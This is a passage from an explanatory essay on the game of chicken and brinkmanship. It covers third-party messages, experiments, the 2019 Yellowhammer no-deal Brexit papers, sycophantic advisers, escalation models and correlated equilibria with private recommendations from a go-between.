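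Without a speaker, the cutoffs are again 2, and both players hold firm 25% of the time. The pacifist can no longer change this. Any message that calms B also calms A, and the pacifist wants both players calm, so the pacifist would send that message whether or not it was true. Neither player can therefore learn anything from it.

The warmonger, by contrast, can now influence A, because a provocation makes B more likely to hold firm and A then holds firm out of fear. In this example the warmonger provokes B when A's cost is between about 2.08 and 2.5. A players in this range would otherwise have yielded but can be scared into holding firm. The chance that both hold firm rises from 25% to 36%. A's average payoff falls from −1 to −1.12 and B's from −1 to −1.23. Kellogg Insight quotes Baliga as saying that "dovish extremist action cannot work", which is true of this game but not of chicken.

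An admission of peaceful intent can help here if it comes from the players themselves. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) show that when fear would otherwise drive every player to arm, exchanging messages can make peace almost certain, provided that very few players would attack a peaceful rival. Fairly tough players announce that they are tough, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. This lets peaceful players risk trusting anyone who sends a friendly message, though a few very tough players also send friendly messages to exploit the peaceful ones.

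So the same admission that invites pressure in chicken can calm a frightened rival. A player may not know which kind of rival they face, and *The Hobbesian Trap* shows why that could justify saying nothing. A small country may or may not have succeeded in building weapons of mass destruction. A greedy great power would attack it if it were unarmed, and a fearful one if it were armed. Proving that it is armed or unarmed therefore risks an attack by one of them. If it stays silent, neither attacks as long as the chance that it is armed is high enough to deter the greedy power but too low to alarm the fearful one. Inspections that revealed the truth would then make war more likely.

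### Public messages in the laboratory

These models assume that people draw careful inferences from what a speaker chooses to say. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested that assumption with 200 people at a university in Mexico City, using the version in which each side arms from fear. Players who both yielded got 95 points each, and a player who yielded to a firm rival got 10. Holding firm earned 95 points against a firm rival and 105 against a yielding one, minus a private cost drawn uniformly from 0 to 95. In equilibrium, players hold firm when their cost is 47.5 or less, which is half the time.

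Some subjects played in pairs. Others played with a third person, who saw one player's cost and then publicly recommended a move. The instructions called the moves A and B to avoid loaded words. The third person was either a peacemaker, who earned most when both players yielded, or a provocateur, who earned most when the player whose cost they had seen held firm and the other yielded. Everyone knew which role the third person had. Subjects played twelve rounds for money and changed partners each round.

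Players held firm 36.4% of the time without a speaker, 18.5% with a peacemaker, and 33.8% with a provocateur. In theory, a peacemaker should make no difference. The change with a provocateur was not statistically significant. Evdokimov and Garfagnini also estimated the rates after each message, allowing for players' costs. The corresponding rate without a speaker was 35.9%.

| Public recommendation | From a peacemaker | From a provocateur |
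|---|---|---|
| Yield | 15.0% held firm | 23.2% held firm |
| Hold firm | 57.3% held firm | 46.1% held firm |

People tended to follow the recommendation whoever made it. After a recommendation to yield, the difference between the two kinds of speaker was not statistically significant, though the estimates do not rule out a modest one. The 57.3% figure is less reliable than the others because inexperienced peacemakers recommended holding firm in only 15 of 168 messages.

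The speakers did not behave as the theory predicts either. Provocateurs should have recommended holding firm about 11% of the time, when the cost they saw was in the middle of the range. They did so about half the time, with no clear relation to the cost, so the players were responding to messages that contained almost no information about costs.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as focal points, Schelling's term for something that draws people's expectations to the same outcome. If each player thinks the other will follow a public suggestion to yield, both can safely yield. But this effect may wear off. People who had already played a full set of rounds without a speaker held firm about equally often whether a peacemaker recommended yielding (29%) or holding firm (30%). A provocateur's recommendations still affected their choices.

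Khan's experiments, reported in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (2017), also used the game of mutual fear, but recommendations from a third party had no statistically significant effect on how often people chose the aggressive move. In a separate experiment, messages between the players did reduce aggressive play.

Neither experiment used chicken, so neither tests the peace rally. A focal point might even have the opposite effect in chicken, because if B expects A to obey a public call to yield, B's best move is to hold firm. The Mexico City result supports public calls for peace between frightened rivals, but it does not show whether a public appeal to one player in chicken would embolden the other.

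### The no-deal Brexit papers

In 2019 the British government faced this question in public. The United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted a better withdrawal agreement than his predecessor, Theresa May, had negotiated. He said the country would leave without an agreement if it had to. That would have hurt both sides, though not necessarily equally, so the dispute somewhat resembled chicken.

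Operation Yellowhammer was the government's programme for handling a no-deal departure. Its planning assumptions leaked on 18 August, shortly before Johnson met the leaders of France and Germany. According to Michigan Public (2019), a source told the *Financial Times* that a former minister had leaked the paper "in an attempt to influence discussions with EU leaders". Philip Hammond, May's former finance minister, demanded an apology, as PoliticsHome's *Philip Hammond demands apology from Number 10* reports. He argued that the paper dated from August, when he was no longer in office.

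Parliament then voted to make the government publish the papers. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019) contains the assumptions as they stood on 2 August. Between 50% and 85% of lorries using the shortest Channel crossings might not be ready for French customs, and traffic there could fall to 40–60% of its normal level within a day. Three-quarters of the country's medicines came by that route. Some fresh food would become scarcer and prices would rise, but there would be no overall food shortage.

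Michael Gove, the minister responsible, published the assumptions but refused to release messages between named officials and advisers about the decision to suspend Parliament. He argued in his covering letters that ministers need "free and frank advice" and that officials need a protected space to give it. This objection differs from the one about bargaining because it doesn't depend on what the rival learns. Advisers who expect to see their warnings in the newspapers may write milder ones, leaving the minister less informed.

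The UK Government also tried to correct what readers might infer. Its *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) describes the assumptions as a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible outcome rather than the most likely one. The Scottish Government said its copy called them a "base scenario". In a negotiation, a rival who mistakes a worst case for a forecast will think the other side is more frightened than it is.

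Meanwhile, opponents of leaving without a deal were passing a law. On 2 September Johnson said, in a statement that The Spectator Australia reproduced, that a vote for delay would "chop the legs out from under the UK position" and make further negotiation "absolutely impossible". Two days later the Conservative MP John Redwood told the Commons that the EU would offer a good deal only if it believed the country would otherwise leave without one, which he called "our only lever" (*My contribution to the debate on the European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 6)*, 2019).

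The Commons passed the bill by 327 votes to 299, according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson defeated again as Commons backs bill blocking no-deal Brexit*, and it became law on 9 September. As an MP summarised it in Hansard (2019), the official record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister had to ask for a delay until 31 January unless the Commons approved either a deal or leaving without one by 19 October.

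The leaked Yellowhammer papers described how bad a collision would be, but the law took away part of the prime minister's freedom to choose one. That is the reverse of throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which takes away a driver's freedom to swerve. If the EU bargained harder in September because it expected a request for delay, the law was the cause, not an official's candour about medicines.

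The EU may have learned little from the papers. Gove wrote to Parliament that the British government had already published about 750 communications on leaving without a deal since August 2018. According to the assumptions, France had built the infrastructure and computer systems for customs checks on British goods, so it probably knew before the leak that there might be queues at its ports.

The papers also contain a forecast that businesses and the public would remain poorly prepared, partly because nobody knew what form the departure would take. In his statement, Johnson listed preparations for leaving among the reasons a deal was becoming more likely, and the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit Brief Newsletter* (2019) reports that the government had announced £2.1 billion for them on 31 July. Real preparation makes a collision less damaging and so raises a player's critical risk. But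 officials cannot prepare for shortages that nobody will write down. Uncertainty may have helped put pressure on the EU, but it also left British firms less ready for the outcome the government was threatening.

By 19 October Johnson had a new agreement. He told MPs that it removed the "backstop", a guarantee in May's agreement that he said would have kept the country in the EU's customs union against its will (Hansard). In return he had accepted special arrangements for Northern Ireland. Three days later he defended them by saying they would end after four years unless a majority of the Northern Ireland Assembly voted to keep them (Parallel Parliament, *197 Boris Johnson debates involving the Cabinet Office*).

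Negotiation continued after the leak, the publication of the papers and the new law, and it produced an agreement that Johnson preferred to May's. This disproves the strongest version of the claim.

Johnson's Brexit deal doesn't show that candour was harmless, since nobody can know what deal he would have got without the leak or the law. The EU might have conceded more, or the talks might have failed. Both sides gave something up, so who yielded more depends on how one weighs the backstop against Northern Ireland.

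The law also left some danger of a departure without a deal. It required Johnson to ask for a delay, but the EU still had to grant one, and DW quotes him as saying that there were "no circumstances" in which he would ask. European leaders may have still thought such a departure was possible, in which case Redwood's leverage was weaker but still worked. The leak, the law and Johnson's defiance all came within a few weeks of one another, so we cannot tell from the outcome how much each one mattered.

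## The case for candid private advice

If the Yellowhammer papers weakened the British position, it was because the EU saw them. Advice that stays private cannot embolden a rival this way, so the case for it depends mainly on how it helps the principal. If an adviser isn't candid, the principal has to guess at the odds, and advisers can have good career reasons to hold back.

### Advisers who back bad gambles

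In a 2026 paper, Axelrod and Page, game theorists at the University of Michigan, describe a "rational sycophant", an adviser who supports a plan despite expecting it to do harm. They found that this can benefit the adviser even if the leader punishes bad advice and rewards good advice equally. For this to happen, most of the plan's possible outcomes must be good, but its average outcome must be bad (Ford School of Public Policy, *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'*, 2026). A small chance of catastrophe can produce both.

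Chicken easily meets the conditions. Suppose a collision is worth −15 and the rival holds firm 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, a player gets 9 by holding firm and 7 by yielding. But yielding is better on average, at 6.4 compared with 5.4, because a collision leaves the player 18 points worse off than yielding would.

Now suppose the adviser gains one point of credit when the recommended move turns out better than the alternative, and loses one when it turns out worse. Recommending that the player hold firm earns 0.7 on average, and recommending that they yield loses 0.7. However bad a collision would be, the adviser does best by recommending firmness whenever the rival is less than 50% likely to hold firm, while the principal should yield once that probability passes 10%. If a collision were worth 0, their interests would conflict only between 40% and 50%. A worse collision therefore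 widens the range of cases in which this adviser gives bad advice.

A leader may take a long time to notice bad advice in a game of chicken. If the rival backs down 85% of the time, an adviser who always recommends firmness has a 52% chance of being right in four contests in a row. A candid adviser who recommends yielding will look timid whenever the rival would have backed down. Axelrod and Page conclude that a leader may be unable to tell a rational sycophant from a wise counsellor even after seeing the result, and that the sycophant may gain influence.

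Their examples include the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch. Axelrod also thinks sycophancy probably contributed to the Russian and American presidents' optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. These cases are weak evidence for the mechanism because all are known failures, and an adviser who sincerely misjudged the odds would have given the same advice as one who was protecting a career. The researchers say only that supporting such decisions "may have been rational given the advisers' incentives".

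Axelrod and Page recommend that leaders judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning instead of by results, and that formal procedures require them to consider the worst case. They admit that leaders find it hard not to reward advice that turned out well.

In the example, a candid adviser saves the principal one point on average, provided the rival still holds firm 15% of the time. But a rival who knows that the principal has good advisers may behave differently, even without hearing the advice. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove that in almost any game some additional information would hurt a player, unless one limits in advance how the game may change. Their simplest example is a game with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first move hurts the second mover. A driver in chicken who sees the rival's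 steering wheel fly out of the window is in the same position. Whether private candour helps therefore depends on what the principal learns and how the rival responds to an informed opponent.

### How far each side will escalate

Sorokin and Winter work this out for brinkmanship. In their model two sides escalate, and disaster strikes at a level neither can foresee. Each side decides how far to escalate before it yields. The side that yields first gets 1 and its rival gets 1 + θ, where θ (theta) is the extra value of winning. If disaster comes first, both get 0. Each side has only an estimate of its own θ. It doesn't know the rival's estimate, only how likely each possible estimate is.

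A side that is deciding whether to climb a little further puts the safe payoff of 1 at risk, since disaster may strike during that step. In return it may gain θ, if the rival yields during the same step. The side should stop where the two balance:

chance of disaster in the next small step × 1 = chance that the rival yields in that step × θ

Sides with higher estimates climb further, so the condition also fixes how much further. In symbols,

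E′(θ) = θ × f(θ) / (1 − F(θ))

Here E(θ) is the total disaster risk that a side with estimate θ plans to bear, scaled so that the side's chance of getting that far without disaster is e^(−E). E′ is the rate at which E grows with θ. F(θ) is the share of possible rivals with lower estimates, and f(θ) is how densely estimates cluster around θ. The fraction is therefore the rate at which rivals still holding out give up.

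If every estimate θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that a side reaches its own stopping point without disaster is (1 − θ)e^θ. A side will therefore accept a 2% risk of disaster before yielding if its estimate is 0.2, an 18% risk if it is 0.5, and a 75% risk if it is 0.9.

The model also has equilibria in which one side is more stubborn than the other only because both expect it. Sorokin and Winter rule these out by giving each side a tiny chance of being a reckless type and then letting that chance shrink to zero.

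The confrontation ends when the side with the lower estimate yields, unless disaster comes first. To find the probability of peace, rank the possible estimates from 0 (the lowest) to 1 (the highest), and let θ(v) be the estimate at rank v. Then

P = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − u) e^(−E(u)) du, where E(u) = ∫₀ᵘ θ(v)/(1 − v) dv

E(u) is the risk that a side of rank u plans to bear, and 2(1 − u) weights each rank u by how likely it is to be the lower of two ranks picked at random. The formula averages the chance of avoiding disaster over all the ranks at which the confrontation might end. When estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, P is 0.873.

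If both sides have the same θ and know it, the formula reduces to 2/(2 + θ), which can also be derived more quickly. Neither side can let its stopping point be predictable, so each yields at random. To keep the other side indifferent between stopping and going on, each must yield at 1/θ times the rate at which disaster strikes. Together they yield at 2/θ times the disaster rate, so the chance that one of them yields before disaster strikes is 2/(2 + θ).

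### Why the kind of escalation drops out

Under the formula, the probability of peace is the same whether escalation is a ladder with a few dangerous rungs or one with many fairly safe ones. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, had already proved the equivalent result for the damage that brinkmanship causes, and Sorokin and Winter credit the idea to that paper.

When each step becomes safer, every type of side takes enough extra steps to keep its total risk exactly the same. A side with an estimate of 0.5, for example, will run an 18% risk of disaster before yielding. It climbs about ten steps if each carries a 2% risk, and about 19 if each carries a 1% risk. Sorokin and Winter conclude that nobody should assume that hotlines, wider buffer zones or tighter control of launch authority will raise the probability of peace just by making each step safer, though such measures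 may help in other ways.

The result holds only if both sides know how dangerous each step is. Suppose both believe that each step carries a 1% risk when the true figure is 2%. They escalate as far as they would at 1%, and so bear twice the risk they intended. With estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of peace falls from 0.87 to 0.79, as if the stakes had doubled. Ellsberg and his superiors made this kind of mistake when they underestimated the chance of war in 1962. An adviser who corrects it brings the risk back to what the principal meant to accept, though escalation itself becomes no safer.

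### Knowing what winning is worth

Sorokin and Winter's main result concerns a different kind of advice, about what the principal stands to gain. They compare sides that have only a rough idea of their own θ with sides that know it accurately. Accurate advice may raise or lower a side's estimate, but leaves it unchanged on average. They prove that if both sides' private information improves in this way, peace becomes more likely and each side's average payoff rises.

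The table shows three cases in which the true θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. Sorokin and Winter give the probabilities of peace, and the payoffs follow from their formulas.

| Highest possible θ | Peace if neither side knows its own θ | Peace if each side privately knows its own θ | Average payoff without and with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 1 and 1.15 |
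| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 1 and 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 | 1 and 2.10 |

If neither side knows its own θ, both treat it as the average, so they are identical. Each then earns exactly 1, the same as if it had yielded at the start. The risk of disaster offsets the entire value of the prize, however large, whereas some of that value remains when the sides have private knowledge.

This happens because a side that learns that winning is worth little gives up sooner, while one that learns that it is worth a lot holds out longer. The earlier concession usually matters more than the longer resistance, because the confrontation ends as soon as either side yields. The side with more to gain also wins more often, which raises the average payoff.

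Better-informed sides are no more cautious on average. In the first row of the table, E, the risk each side plans to bear, averages 0.5 with or without the knowledge. But the knowledge lowers the average E at which the first side plans to yield from 0.25 to 0.17.

This explanation is incomplete. When one side's information improves, its rival's best response also changes, and sides that learn they have a lot to gain become less willing to concede. Sorokin and Winter had to recalculate the whole equilibrium at every stage between poor and good information to show that the earlier concessions always outweigh this extra persistence.

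An adviser who measures the prize accurately makes peace more likely, but a sycophant who exaggerates it makes peace less likely. In one example, raising the average of θ from 1/2 to 2/3 by making high values more likely reduces the probability of peace from 0.873 to 0.805. The average payoff also falls, from 1.155 to 1.120, even though the prize is worth more. If the higher estimates came from flattery, the probability of peace would fall by the same amount, and the winner would not get the larger prize.

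All of this assumes that what one side learns about its own stakes reveals nothing about the other's. An estimate of the oil in a disputed field would break that assumption, because both sides value the oil. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases. The assumption also prevents a rival from inferring the advice without hearing it. The rival knows that the principal has better information than before, and allows for that, but cannot work out what the information is. A principal whose stakes are obvious to outsiders would not have this protection.

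### When only one side has a candid adviser

An adviser usually serves one side, and the result for informing both sides only partly applies to that case. If the two sides start out alike, slightly improving one side's information raises the probability of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. Sorokin and Winter could not settle whether a large improvement on one side can ever leave peace less likely than before, but their numerical searches found no such case.

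When one side knows more than the other, better information can make disaster more likely. In one example, each side's θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One side knows its own value exactly, and the other knows so little that its estimate is almost always close to 1/2. The probability of peace is then above 0.9999. If the ignorant side learns its own value exactly, the probability drops to 0.873. If its information improves gradually, the probability falls below 0.873 and then recovers to that level as the side approaches full knowledge.

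The earlier peace favored the rival. A side that always thinks the prize is worth about 1/2 cannot match a rival that sometimes knows it is worth nearly 1, so it yields almost at once to nearly every rival. Sorokin and Winter do not rank the payoffs when only one side learns, but the payoffs can be calculated for this example. The ignorant side averages about 1.00, no more than it would get by giving up at the start, and the rival averages about 1.50. When both are fully informed, each averages 1.15.

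Candid private advice therefore helps the principal here but hurts the rival, and it raises the chance of disaster from almost zero to 13%. An adviser who cares only about the principal should still give it. One who also cares about avoiding a war has a harder choice, and so does an outside government deciding whether to share intelligence with the weaker party in a dispute.

The model does not address what the principal should tell the rival. Sorokin and Winter state explicitly that their result is not an argument for transparency, because the rival receives no information, or against strategic ambiguity.

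### Fear of collision in the same terms

The payoffs from chicken fit the model once they are on its scale, in which disaster is worth 0 and yielding is worth 1. The conversion is

θ = (win − yield) / (yield − collision)

In the original payoff table, winning is worth 9, yielding 3 and a collision 0, so θ is 6/3, or 2. If a collision is worth −15, θ is 6/18, or 1/3. The payoff of 7 for yielding together doesn't affect θ, because this confrontation ends as soon as one side yields. Nalebuff instead used θ/(1 + θ), which is 2/3 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Powell's definition of resolve gives the same values.

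If two sides are identical and know it, the probability of peace is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.50, with the milder collision and 2/(2 + 1/3), or 0.86, with the worse one. Disaster is much less likely when both sides fear it more.

Payoffs on the θ scale can't be compared directly across these two cases because the unit changes. One unit is the payoff gap between yielding and colliding, which is 3 points in the first case and 18 in the second. In points, each side averages exactly 3 in both cases. Worse collisions happen less often, and in this model the lower frequency offsets the greater loss from each one.

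The theorem deals with what winning is worth, so private advice about how bad a collision would be needs separate treatment. Suppose each side's collision payoff is equally likely to be 0 or −15, independently of the other's. If neither side knows its own collision payoff, both treat a collision as worth −7.5, the probability of peace is 0.78 and each side averages 3 points. If each side privately learns its own, the probability of peace rises to 0.79 and the average payoff to 4.1.

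But if the worse figure is −60 instead of −15, the same knowledge lowers the probability of peace from 0.92 to 0.85. Learning that a collision would be mild raises a side's θ by more than learning that it would be severe lowers it, so the average θ rises, and higher stakes make peace less likely. The average payoff still rises from 3 to 4.4, because sides that learn they have little to fear do much better, and those that learn they have a lot to fear can always yield at the start and get 3. The knowledge again benefits the people who have it, but whether it also prevents collisions depends on the numbers.

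### When a costlier conflict invites demands

In Sorokin and Winter's model, a worse disaster makes peace more likely. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model the sides as bargaining over land and find that a worse disaster makes peace less likely over part of the range.

Each player starts with a share of a disputed territory and can claim more of it. A claim is an irrevocable order for the army to move in. If neither player makes a claim, nothing changes. If both do, there is a conflict. If only one does, the other can give up the land or fight. The winner of a conflict takes the whole territory, and each side bears the cost of the conflict whether it wins or loses. Making a claim also has a separate cost, such as sanctions, and only the claimant knows how large it is. This cost may be negative for a leader who gains at home by looking tough.

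A sensible claimant asks for the most land that the other player would give up without a fight. That amount grows with the harm a conflict would do, so a successful claim becomes more valuable. But the outcome when both players make claims and end up in conflict also becomes worse. While the harm is fairly low, the extra land matters more, so claims become more common as the harm increases. Once conflict is so harmful that a player would surrender all the land to avoid it, a claimant can't demand any more, and further increases in harm only deter claims.

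A numerical example illustrates both points. Suppose two equally strong players each hold half the land, and moving first gives no military advantage. A share of the land is worth its square root, so all of it is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. The cost of making a claim is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Cost of conflict to each player | Share of the land a claimant demands | Chance that each player makes a claim | Chance of conflict |
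|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 59% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 61% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 47% | 22% |

The increase in the first three rows is small compared with the fall that follows, though the sizes depend on the assumptions. Baliga and Sjöström prove the rise and fall in general for evenly matched players. They think it may explain the many provocations and proxy wars during the Cold War, when a direct war would have been disastrous. They also report a conversation about Berlin in which Khrushchev said the city was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he answered "No", and added, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

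The most important difference between the two models is their assumption about the prize. In Sorokin and Winter's model, the sides fight over something of fixed value, so a worse collision lowers θ without changing the gain from winning. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players can divide the prize, and the claimant demands more when the other player is more afraid, so the gain from winning grows as the collision gets worse. A rival who can only demand one particular thing, such as the removal of a missile base, is closer to the first model, while a rival who can keep increasing its demands is closer to the second.

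The timing also differs, because Sorokin and Winter's sides can yield at any point as the danger grows, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's players make a single choice that they cannot take back. If both make a claim at the same moment, conflict follows immediately. Baliga and Sjöström's players are more careful when they expect to meet again, because a player who loses land in one round will be more aggressive in the next. In one example, each player makes a claim 20% of the time when the game is played once, but neither makes a claim in the first round when it is played twice.

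Changing only one player's cost of conflict has a more predictable effect. Baliga and Sjöström find that a player who lowers their own cost, for example by building missile defences, usually makes the rival less likely to challenge. The exception is when each side arms out of fear and the player's own cost of conflict is high, because a tougher player then frightens the rival into challenging.

Making the land more valuable to its owner can backfire. A government that builds settlements on disputed land could lose more in a conflict, so it may be willing to give up part of the land to avoid one, even if the settlements make it look more committed. In Sorokin and Winter's model, by contrast, a side with more to gain always holds out longer. The difference again comes from the divisible prize, because a player who can lose everything in a war has a reason to settle for part of the prize.

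In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players all know what a conflict would cost each of them, so the result applies to fear that the rival can see. Private advice would leave the rival guessing. Baliga and Sjöström suggest extending the model to this case, and expect that a player who privately has a lot to fear would benefit, because the rival would moderate its demands to avoid a refusal. In the example above, a player whose cost of conflict is 0.5 would surrender all the land if asked. If the rival believes the cost is 0.1, it will demand only 84%, and the frightened player will keep the remaining 16%. But secrecy can also cause a conflict, because a rival that believes the cost is 0.5 when it is really 0.1 will demand everything, and the player will fight.

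## One adviser giving private recommendations to both sides

When an adviser serves only one player, the rival may have to guess that player's move and may guess wrong. An adviser to both players can coordinate their moves without lying to either. This adviser could be a diplomat, a machine or an AI model. The game theorist Robert Aumann described the idea in 1974, and the result is called a correlated equilibrium.

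### Three outcomes and four conditions

In the original payoff table, a player gets 9 for holding firm when the rival yields, 3 for yielding when the rival holds firm, 7 if both yield and 0 if they collide. Aumann's go-between picks one of three outcomes at random, with equal odds: the first player holds firm and the second yields, the second holds firm and the first yields, or both yield. The go-between then tells each player only their own move. Both players know the three outcomes and the odds.

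A player who hears "hold firm" knows that the rival heard "yield", because only one of the three outcomes has this player holding firm. Obeying therefore brings 9 rather than 7. For a player who hears "yield", the rival is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Yielding brings 3 or 7, an average of 5, while holding firm brings 0 or 9, an average of 4.5, so this player obeys too. Hearing "hold firm" lowers the chance of meeting a firm rival to zero, and hearing "yield" raises it to 1/2, which is above the critical risk of 2/5.

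Each player gets 9, 3 and 7 equally often, an average of 6⅓, compared with 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium. They never collide.

Other probabilities also work, within limits. Let a be the probability that the go-between tells the first player to hold firm and the rival to yield, b the probability of the reverse, c the probability that it tells both to yield, and d the probability that it tells both to hold firm. Duffy and Feltovich derive the conditions under which each player will obey if the other does.

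| | Obeys "hold firm" if | Obeys "yield" if |
|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 2a ≥ 3d | 3b ≥ 2c |
| **Rival** | 2b ≥ 3d | 3a ≥ 2c |

The 2 and the 3 are the gain and the loss that set the critical risk of 2/5. Because of the conditions on "yield", the adviser cannot tell both players to yield every time and give them 7 each. Both players can yield together at most one and a half times as often as either one wins alone. The best plan that treats them equally has each player winning alone 2/7 of the time and both yielding 3/7 of the time, which gives each of them 6 3/7 on average.

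Players may also have good reason to obey a go-between who harms them. Suppose the go-between tells only the first player to hold firm 40% of the time, only the second 40% of the time, and both the other 20%. A player who hears "hold firm" faces a one in three chance of a collision, which is below the 2/5 threshold, so the player obeys. All four conditions hold, yet each player averages only 4.8, less than in the mixed equilibrium. The conditions guarantee only that neither player can do better by disobeying alone. Both players ignoring the go-between is also always an equilibrium.

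Aumann later argued, in 1987, that correlated equilibrium does not need a go-between. Forges and Ray (2024) describe this result as a foundation for correlated equilibrium in decision theory, independent of Nash equilibrium, which assumes that players maximise their expected payoff given what they privately know. Faruk Gul objected that the argument depends on players starting from the same beliefs about the odds, which is hard to justify. A go-between who announces the odds gives players those shared beliefs.

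### What discretion is worth

The scheme fails if the adviser tells one player what the other was told. A player who is told to yield and learns that the rival was told the same will hold firm and get 9 instead of 7.

If the go-between leaks every recommendation to one player, that player holds firm in two of the three outcomes. The rival is told to yield in both, and would still obey after finding out about the leak, because the informed player is now certain to hold firm. The informed player averages 7 and the rival averages 5. If the go-between told both players everything, they would have no usable guidance when both were told to yield. If they played the mixed equilibrium in those cases, each would average 5.8 overall.

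The go-between can do all this without saying anything false, because the odds are public and each recommendation is real. An adviser's silence can reveal that a player is timid, but if the go-between never repeats any recommendation, refusing to repeat one reveals nothing.

Keeping the recommendations private adds little in this table, however. The players could agree to toss a coin in public, with one holding firm on heads and the other on tails. Neither would want to break the agreement after seeing the coin, and each would average 6. Aumann's scheme raises that average by a third of a point.

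### A go-between who knows that one player is afraid

If only the first player's collision payoff falls to −15, the loss of 3 becomes 18, and that player's condition for obeying "yield" loosens from 3b ≥ 2c to 18b ≥ 2c. Because a collision is now worse, the player will obey as long as the adviser tells both players to yield at most nine times for every time the rival holds firm alone, up from one and a half times.

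The looser condition does not necessarily hurt the frightened player. If the go-between wants the highest combined payoff, the best odds are 6/16 for the frightened player to win alone, 1/16 for the rival to win alone and 9/16 for both to yield. The frightened player then averages 7.5 and the rival 5.6. The frightened player will obey "yield" if there is a one in ten chance that the rival is holding firm, but the rival needs a much higher chance that the frightened player is, so the go-between has to let the frightened player win far more often.

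The rival may not agree to this. Without a go-between, the risk-dominant outcome is that the frightened player yields, which gives the rival a payoff of 9. A rival who expects that outcome has reason to accept only a go-between who tells the frightened player to yield almost every time, and the frightened player will obey. A go-between could also ignore the fear and treat both players equally, with odds of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and both would still follow the advice. The obedience conditions allow all three arrangements, so they don't determine which is fair.

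The go-between also has to know that the fear is real. Suppose an ordinary player pretends to be frightened and the go-between uses the odds that maximise the combined payoff. When told to yield, the pretender has only a 1/10 chance of meeting a rival who holds firm, so the pretender holds firm instead. The pretender averages 8.4 and the rival 2.8, and they collide one time in 16.

A go-between who doesn't know the payoffs may be able to learn them from refusals. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) models a moderator who announces odds, makes private recommendations over many rounds and sees only what the players do. If players may choose any move that is at least as good for them as the recommended one, the moderator can work out how each player weighs gains against losses, which in chicken is the critical risk. If players always choose their best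 move, the moderator generally learns less. In both cases the moderator can improve the recommendations so that the players' total incentive to disobey grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the players in this model judge each recommendation on its merits, whereas a player who wanted to mislead the moderator might refuse one to seem frightened or fearless.

### Do people obey?

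Cason and Sharma tested private recommendations in 2007 with a version of chicken that paid 48 for winning alone, 9 for yielding alone, 39 if both yielded and 3 for a collision. The recommendations had each player win alone 37.5% of the time and both yield 25% of the time. If both obeyed, each could expect about 31 points, compared with just over 20 in the mixed equilibrium. People obeyed roughly 80% of the time. That is a high rate, because a player told to yield could expect the same payoff from disobeying, assuming the other player obeyed.

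Cason and Sharma then had people play against robots that always obeyed, and people followed the recommendations much more reliably, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobeyed because they doubted that the other player would obey, not because they minded how much the other player earned.

A high rate of obedience might only mean that people like to do what an experimenter suggests. To test this, Duffy and Feltovich had their Pittsburgh subjects play another twenty rounds, this time with recommendations. Each of four groups got a different set of odds, including the harmful set described above. The fourth set told both players to yield at the same time in 80% of cases, which would pay well if everyone obeyed but fails the condition on "yield". A player who hears "yield" has only a one in nine chance of meeting a firm rival, and so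 should hold firm.

| Odds the go-between used | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations obeyed | Rate expected in the mixed equilibrium | Collisions | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wins alone 1/3, both yield 1/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Each wins alone 1/2 | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Each wins alone 40%, both hold firm 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
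| Each wins alone 10%, both yield 80% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 16.9% | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |

Only the first two groups obeyed well above the chance rate. The fourth group learned to ignore the recommendations. By the last five rounds, it followed "hold firm" less than a quarter of the time, though that was the only recommendation worth obeying if the other player obeyed too. Two players who would each lose 15 in a collision should obey recommendations drawn from the fourth set of odds, because a one in nine chance of meeting a firm rival is just above their critical risk of 1/10.

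The go-between did not reliably raise earnings. Average payoffs did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the four groups, and the highest average came from the arrangement equivalent to a public coin toss. With Aumann's odds, players disobeyed about 27% of the time, so they still collided in 14% of rounds. Obeying was nevertheless the better choice. Yielding is better when the chance of meeting a firm rival is above 2/5, and at the observed rates that chance was about 50% for a player who heard "yield" and about 27% for one who heard "hold firm".

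Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, tested whether keeping recommendations private makes a difference. They designed a version of chicken in which a public coin toss and Aumann's three outcomes give the same average payoff, 14, compared with 13.25 in the mixed equilibrium. Winning alone paid 17, yielding alone 11 and a collision 2. Ninety-six people played twenty rounds, half with public recommendations and half with private ones.

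| | Public coin toss | Private recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed "hold firm" | 69% | 65% |
| Obeyed "yield" | 88% | 75% |
| Obeyed overall | 78% | 72% |

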